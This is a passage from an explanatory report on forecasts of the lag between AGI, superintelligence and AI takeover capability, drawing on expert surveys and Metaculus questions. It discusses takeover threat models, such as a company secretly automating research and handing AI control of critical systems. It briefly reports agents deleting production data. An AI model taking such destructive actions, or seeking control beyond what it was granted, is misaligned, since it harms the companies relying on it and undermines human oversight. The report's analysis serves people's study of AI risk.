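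Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They think it would have to develop through long use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years. Taken literally, that rules out strong AGI before about 2075, which is close to Lee's median for self-sufficient AI.

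Combining one side's AGI date with the other side's delay is therefore a mistake. Someone who expected strong AGI in 2033 and added 30 years for diffusion would get 2063, a date that neither side's reasoning supports. Strong AGI would by definition already be reliable and quick to learn, which would remove two of the main causes of slow diffusion. Laws, distrust and the time it takes to reorganise a company would remain. A forecaster could argue that these would delay a takeover by years, but would have to make that case separately.

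Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for takeover capability and decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think it depends too much on what people choose to do. In the guide, they write that the limits on AI's power are external to it "and should be", so their view is partly a recommendation. Like the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes that no government slows AI down, theirs could fail because people behave differently than expected. They also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

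All five agree on two points that bear directly on takeover. They think people should not give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. They also think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. A company that secretly automated its research could give AI control of some of these systems and make rapid progress that outsiders don't know about.

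### Adoption, productivity and jobs

People have adopted AI quickly by some measures. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Some companies have given AI agents access to important systems. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that many companies that had rushed to automate business processes were discovering the downsides, such as agents deleting production data. An agent can usually do that only because someone gave it permission to change the data.

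The economic figures look much more ordinary. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 summary of his case, Thompson pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. The evidence on particular occupations is mixed. Narayanan said in the keynote that the number of radiologists had grown and translator employment had stayed more or less stable, whereas the Knight First Amendment Institute essay had listed translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

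Narayanan and Kapoor can explain both sets of figures. They distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it seriously. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study they cite estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, a quarter of the percentage of hours assisted. At that ratio, AI would have to assist with 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. If that took five years, the gain would be about 2 percentage points a year.

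Slow growth now is weak evidence about what happens after AGI, because the AI Futures Project also expects fairly gradual diffusion before then. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if the technology is unlike earlier ones.

These statistics are also a poor guide to when AI could take over. National productivity is an average over millions of workplaces, most of which would be no use to an AI trying to seize power. If an AI company with 5,000 employees handed all its research to AI, the change would affect about 0.003% of American workers, and a model the company kept secret would have no outside users. Usage figures can also overstate AI's power, since a billion people asking for recipes and homework help would give it almost no control over anything. It would be more useful to measure how much AI research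 goes ahead without human review, or how many power grids, payment systems and weapons AI can operate without approval.

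## Surveys and forecasting platforms on the gap between AGI and superintelligence

Greenblatt, Davidson, Cotra and the other forecasters each estimated the lag by their own reasoning, while a few researchers and the forecasting platform Metaculus have asked large groups of people to estimate it. AI researchers' answers imply that superintelligence would follow human-level AI by roughly 10 to 25 years, whereas the median on Metaculus is a little over two years. However, the two groups measured the lag from very different starting points.

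### What AI researchers expect

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, answered by 170 of the 549 people invited. Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", would exist at some point. They then gave the probability that AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, and the means were 19% and 62%. Some respondents therefore thought a lag of two years or less much more likely than the typical respondent did, while others doubted that even thirty years would be enough.

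In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation, put similar questions to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352, 738 and 2,778 participants, but only a few hundred of them answered each question about the lag. The questions, as worded in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents gave the chance that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. They also gave the chance that AI would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten.

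The table shows the median answers from all three years, with the number of answers in brackets, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
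| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

The argument in the last row is that once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer is "about even chance", but in 2022 only about a fifth of respondents chose it, while 46% thought the argument was probably wrong and 33% probably right. The 299 people who answered in 2023 disagreed just as widely, and more than half chose an even chance or better.

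Neither survey asked for a median lag, but the answers allow a rough estimate. A respondent whose probability rises from 10% after two years to 60% after thirty reaches 50% after about 24 years if the increase is the same each year, or after about 17 if it is the same each time the lag doubles. The same calculation for Müller and Bostrom's survey gives 11 to 19 years.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Adding 17 to 24 years gives 2064 to 2071 for superintelligence, though the implied median is probably somewhat later because medians of long-tailed distributions don't add exactly. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, which implies superintelligence in the 2050s.

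AI Impacts measured these lags from the point when AI does every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a higher bar than TED-AI, which only has to match the best experts at cognitive tasks, so the lags would be longer if measured from TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to go from TED-AI to superintelligence much faster than these lags imply.

The endpoint, on the other hand, is easier to reach than it sounds, because AI no more capable than people would count if it were vastly cheaper. Even at the slow end of Epoch AI's estimates of how fast costs fall, AI would become about 80 times cheaper in two years, yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better or vastly cheaper by then. Perhaps respondents overlooked the words about cost, or were thinking of robots, whose cost falls more slowly. Lower cost matters for takeover because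 Karnofsky's argument requires only a very large number of human-level systems.

### Metaculus on the months after weak AGI

Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), written by the user casens, asks directly for the lag between weak AGI and superintelligence. Anyone with an account can enter a probability distribution. The median was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025, 33 in October 2025 and 28 in 2026. The number of forecasters grew from 283 to 357 over the same period, so new forecasters may account for some of the change in the median.

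The changes are small compared with the uncertainty. In July 2025, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance that the gap would be less than 8 months and a 25% chance that it would be more than 120 months, including a 12% chance of more than 50 years. The quartiles were almost the same in 2026.

The 28-month lag starts from a very weak definition of general AI. To count as weakly general, a single system only has to pass a simple Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It doesn't have to be able to do research or a job. The question counts an AI as superintelligent once it can do any task people could do in 2021 as well as the best people could. The lag therefore includes all the progress from passing those tests to what most forecasters call AGI.

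In other forecasts on the platform in 2026, the median date was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for a "general AI system" that meets a stricter standard. This 38-month gap is longer than the lag from weak AGI to superintelligence. Taken literally, the medians imply that superintelligence will arrive in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI.

That order makes little sense, and it may arise partly because about 1,900 people forecast general AI and only 357 forecast the lag. But if what other forecasters call AGI is closer to the stricter standard, most or all of the 28 months would have passed by the time AGI arrived. Someone who adds 28 months to Kokotajlo's or Lifland's date for TED-AI will date superintelligence too late.

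The definition of weak AGI could also shorten the measured lag. Weak AGI counts only once somebody has tested for it and announced the result, and companies have little reason to run a set of old tests on a new model. The median date for weak AGI hardly moved between October 2025 and 2026, even though AI improved a great deal. If the announcement comes years after AI could have passed the tests, superintelligence might follow the announcement quickly without any sudden jump in capability.

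In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett asked how long after weak AGI a superintelligent oracle would arrive, meaning an AI that answers questions but doesn't have to act in the world. The median was 20 months in December 2024 and 22 in October 2025, about ten months less than for superintelligence. A shorter wait is plausible because an oracle doesn't need physical skills. But the upper quartile was 159 months, compared with about 120 for full superintelligence, even though an oracle should be no harder to build. Only 240 people had answered, and the two crowds' forecasts are evidently too inconsistent for anyone to read much into a ten-month difference.

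### What the 2026 surveys asked

Most newer surveys are about when AGI will arrive. The 59 people who answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* in February 2026 gave dates for AGI and probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment, but no estimate of the lag between AGI and superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round on when AGI and a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier round, on whether AI that improves AI would lead to an explosion of capabilities. The answers from that earlier round bear on one cause of a short lag between AGI and superintelligence, but they are not estimates of the lag's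 length.

Even the panel's answers about rapid progress are easy to misread. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute reported their average answer of 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and later corrected the wording. That percentage can be very different from the probability, because someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should expect that it probably won't happen and that few panellists will then choose it.

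The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers an outcome closer to takeover. The median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, and 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a lag, because the first is a median year and the second is a share of respondents. The second figure also concerns an actual loss of control rather than the capability to cause one.

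The most recent direct estimates from AI researchers are therefore from 2023, when AI doing most AI research was still hypothetical. Researchers might answer differently after the automation at Anthropic that Chan and colleagues reported, though faster progress between 2022 and 2023 didn't change their answers about the lag.

### How the wording affects the answer

AI forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely a milestone was to arrive within a fixed number of years, and the other half for the year by which it would have a fixed probability of arriving. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 years away in the fixed-probability group. Earlier surveys also found that asking about fixed years produces later forecasts, but nobody knows which wording is more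 accurate.

All the survey questions about the lag gave respondents fixed numbers of years and asked for probabilities. If the question format affects lags as much as it affects arrival dates, people who had to name a year would have given a lag of about 9 to 12 years instead of 17 to 24. For the arrival of human-level AI, Müller and Bostrom instead gave fixed probabilities and asked for years, so adding their lag to their arrival date combines a format that tends to produce early dates with one that tends to produce late dates.

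Asking only about two years and thirty years may also have influenced the answers. Respondents who expected lags of six months and 23 months could both give a high probability for two years, and their answers would not show the difference. Someone with no firm view might assume that two years was meant to be fast and thirty slow, and answer accordingly. The medians are all round numbers and hardly any changed in seven years, as one would expect if many people were giving a general impression.

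Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. Most of the difference came from first showing some of them the odds of other unlikely events. AI experts may be less easily swayed, but they also have no experience of superintelligence to check their answers against.

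### Who chose to answer

Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 75% within thirty years depends heavily on one group. They recruited 72 of their 170 respondents from two conferences on artificial general intelligence that they had hosted or organised. This group's median estimates were 15% within two years and 90% within thirty. The medians were 5% and 50% among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* criticised the sample for this reason in 2017, and its survey went to a much larger group of experts in AI and robotics.

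The AGI researchers also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for members of a Greek association of AI researchers. People who work on AGI may know more about it, but they also probably chose that work because they thought it could succeed soon.

Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published at six major venues in the previous year, so their sample depends less on one community. Only 15% replied, which is normal for a survey of this size, and it's hard to say which way the missing replies would bias the estimated lag. The people who ignored the invitation might include both researchers who think superintelligence is absurd and researchers who are too busy working on it.

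The direction of selection bias is clearer among AI safety leaders. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. A survey of the lag they expect between AGI and superintelligence would have a similar bias, since someone who expects a lag of decades has less reason to worry about AGI itself.

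### Why a good or bad record on dates says little about the lag

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September.

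Forecasters have sometimes predicted the pace of AI progress accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error on any benchmark it covered was a 20-percentage-point underestimate on a cybersecurity test. A review in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the 2016 survey's predictions for specific milestones "just right" overall.

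Even if Todd's finding holds and people generally expect AI to arrive too late, their estimates of the lag between AGI and superintelligence could be either too long or too short. A forecaster might predict AGI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2050, then see AGI arrive in 2030. If AGI came early because AI companies bought far more chips than expected, and they can't keep raising their spending, the lag could be longer than the predicted ten years. If it came early because better algorithms were easy to find, AI researchers should find more of them quickly, and the lag could be much shorter.

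AI researchers seem to treat the date of AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, their median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but their probabilities for superintelligence two and thirty years after that milestone did not change.

Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. If these forecasts are a guide to the lag, people may overestimate how long AI will take to get better at research, but not how long it will take to spread through the economy. The date when AI becomes capable of takeover may depend on both the research and the spread.

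The forecasts for mathematics are more directly relevant. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050, three years after they expected it to do every task better than people. Todd reports that a survey in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, while AI still could not do many ordinary jobs, so researchers had got both the date and the order wrong. If other superhuman abilities also come before AI can do everything people do, less will be left to achieve after AGI, and the lag to superintelligence will be shorter than these surveys imply.

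Nobody can yet score forecasts of the lag between AGI and superintelligence, because AGI hasn't arrived. These forecasts are also conditional, since respondents must assume that AGI exists and predict what happens next. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts as the first remaining challenge. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting what happens after AGI, because no forecaster has experience of such a world.
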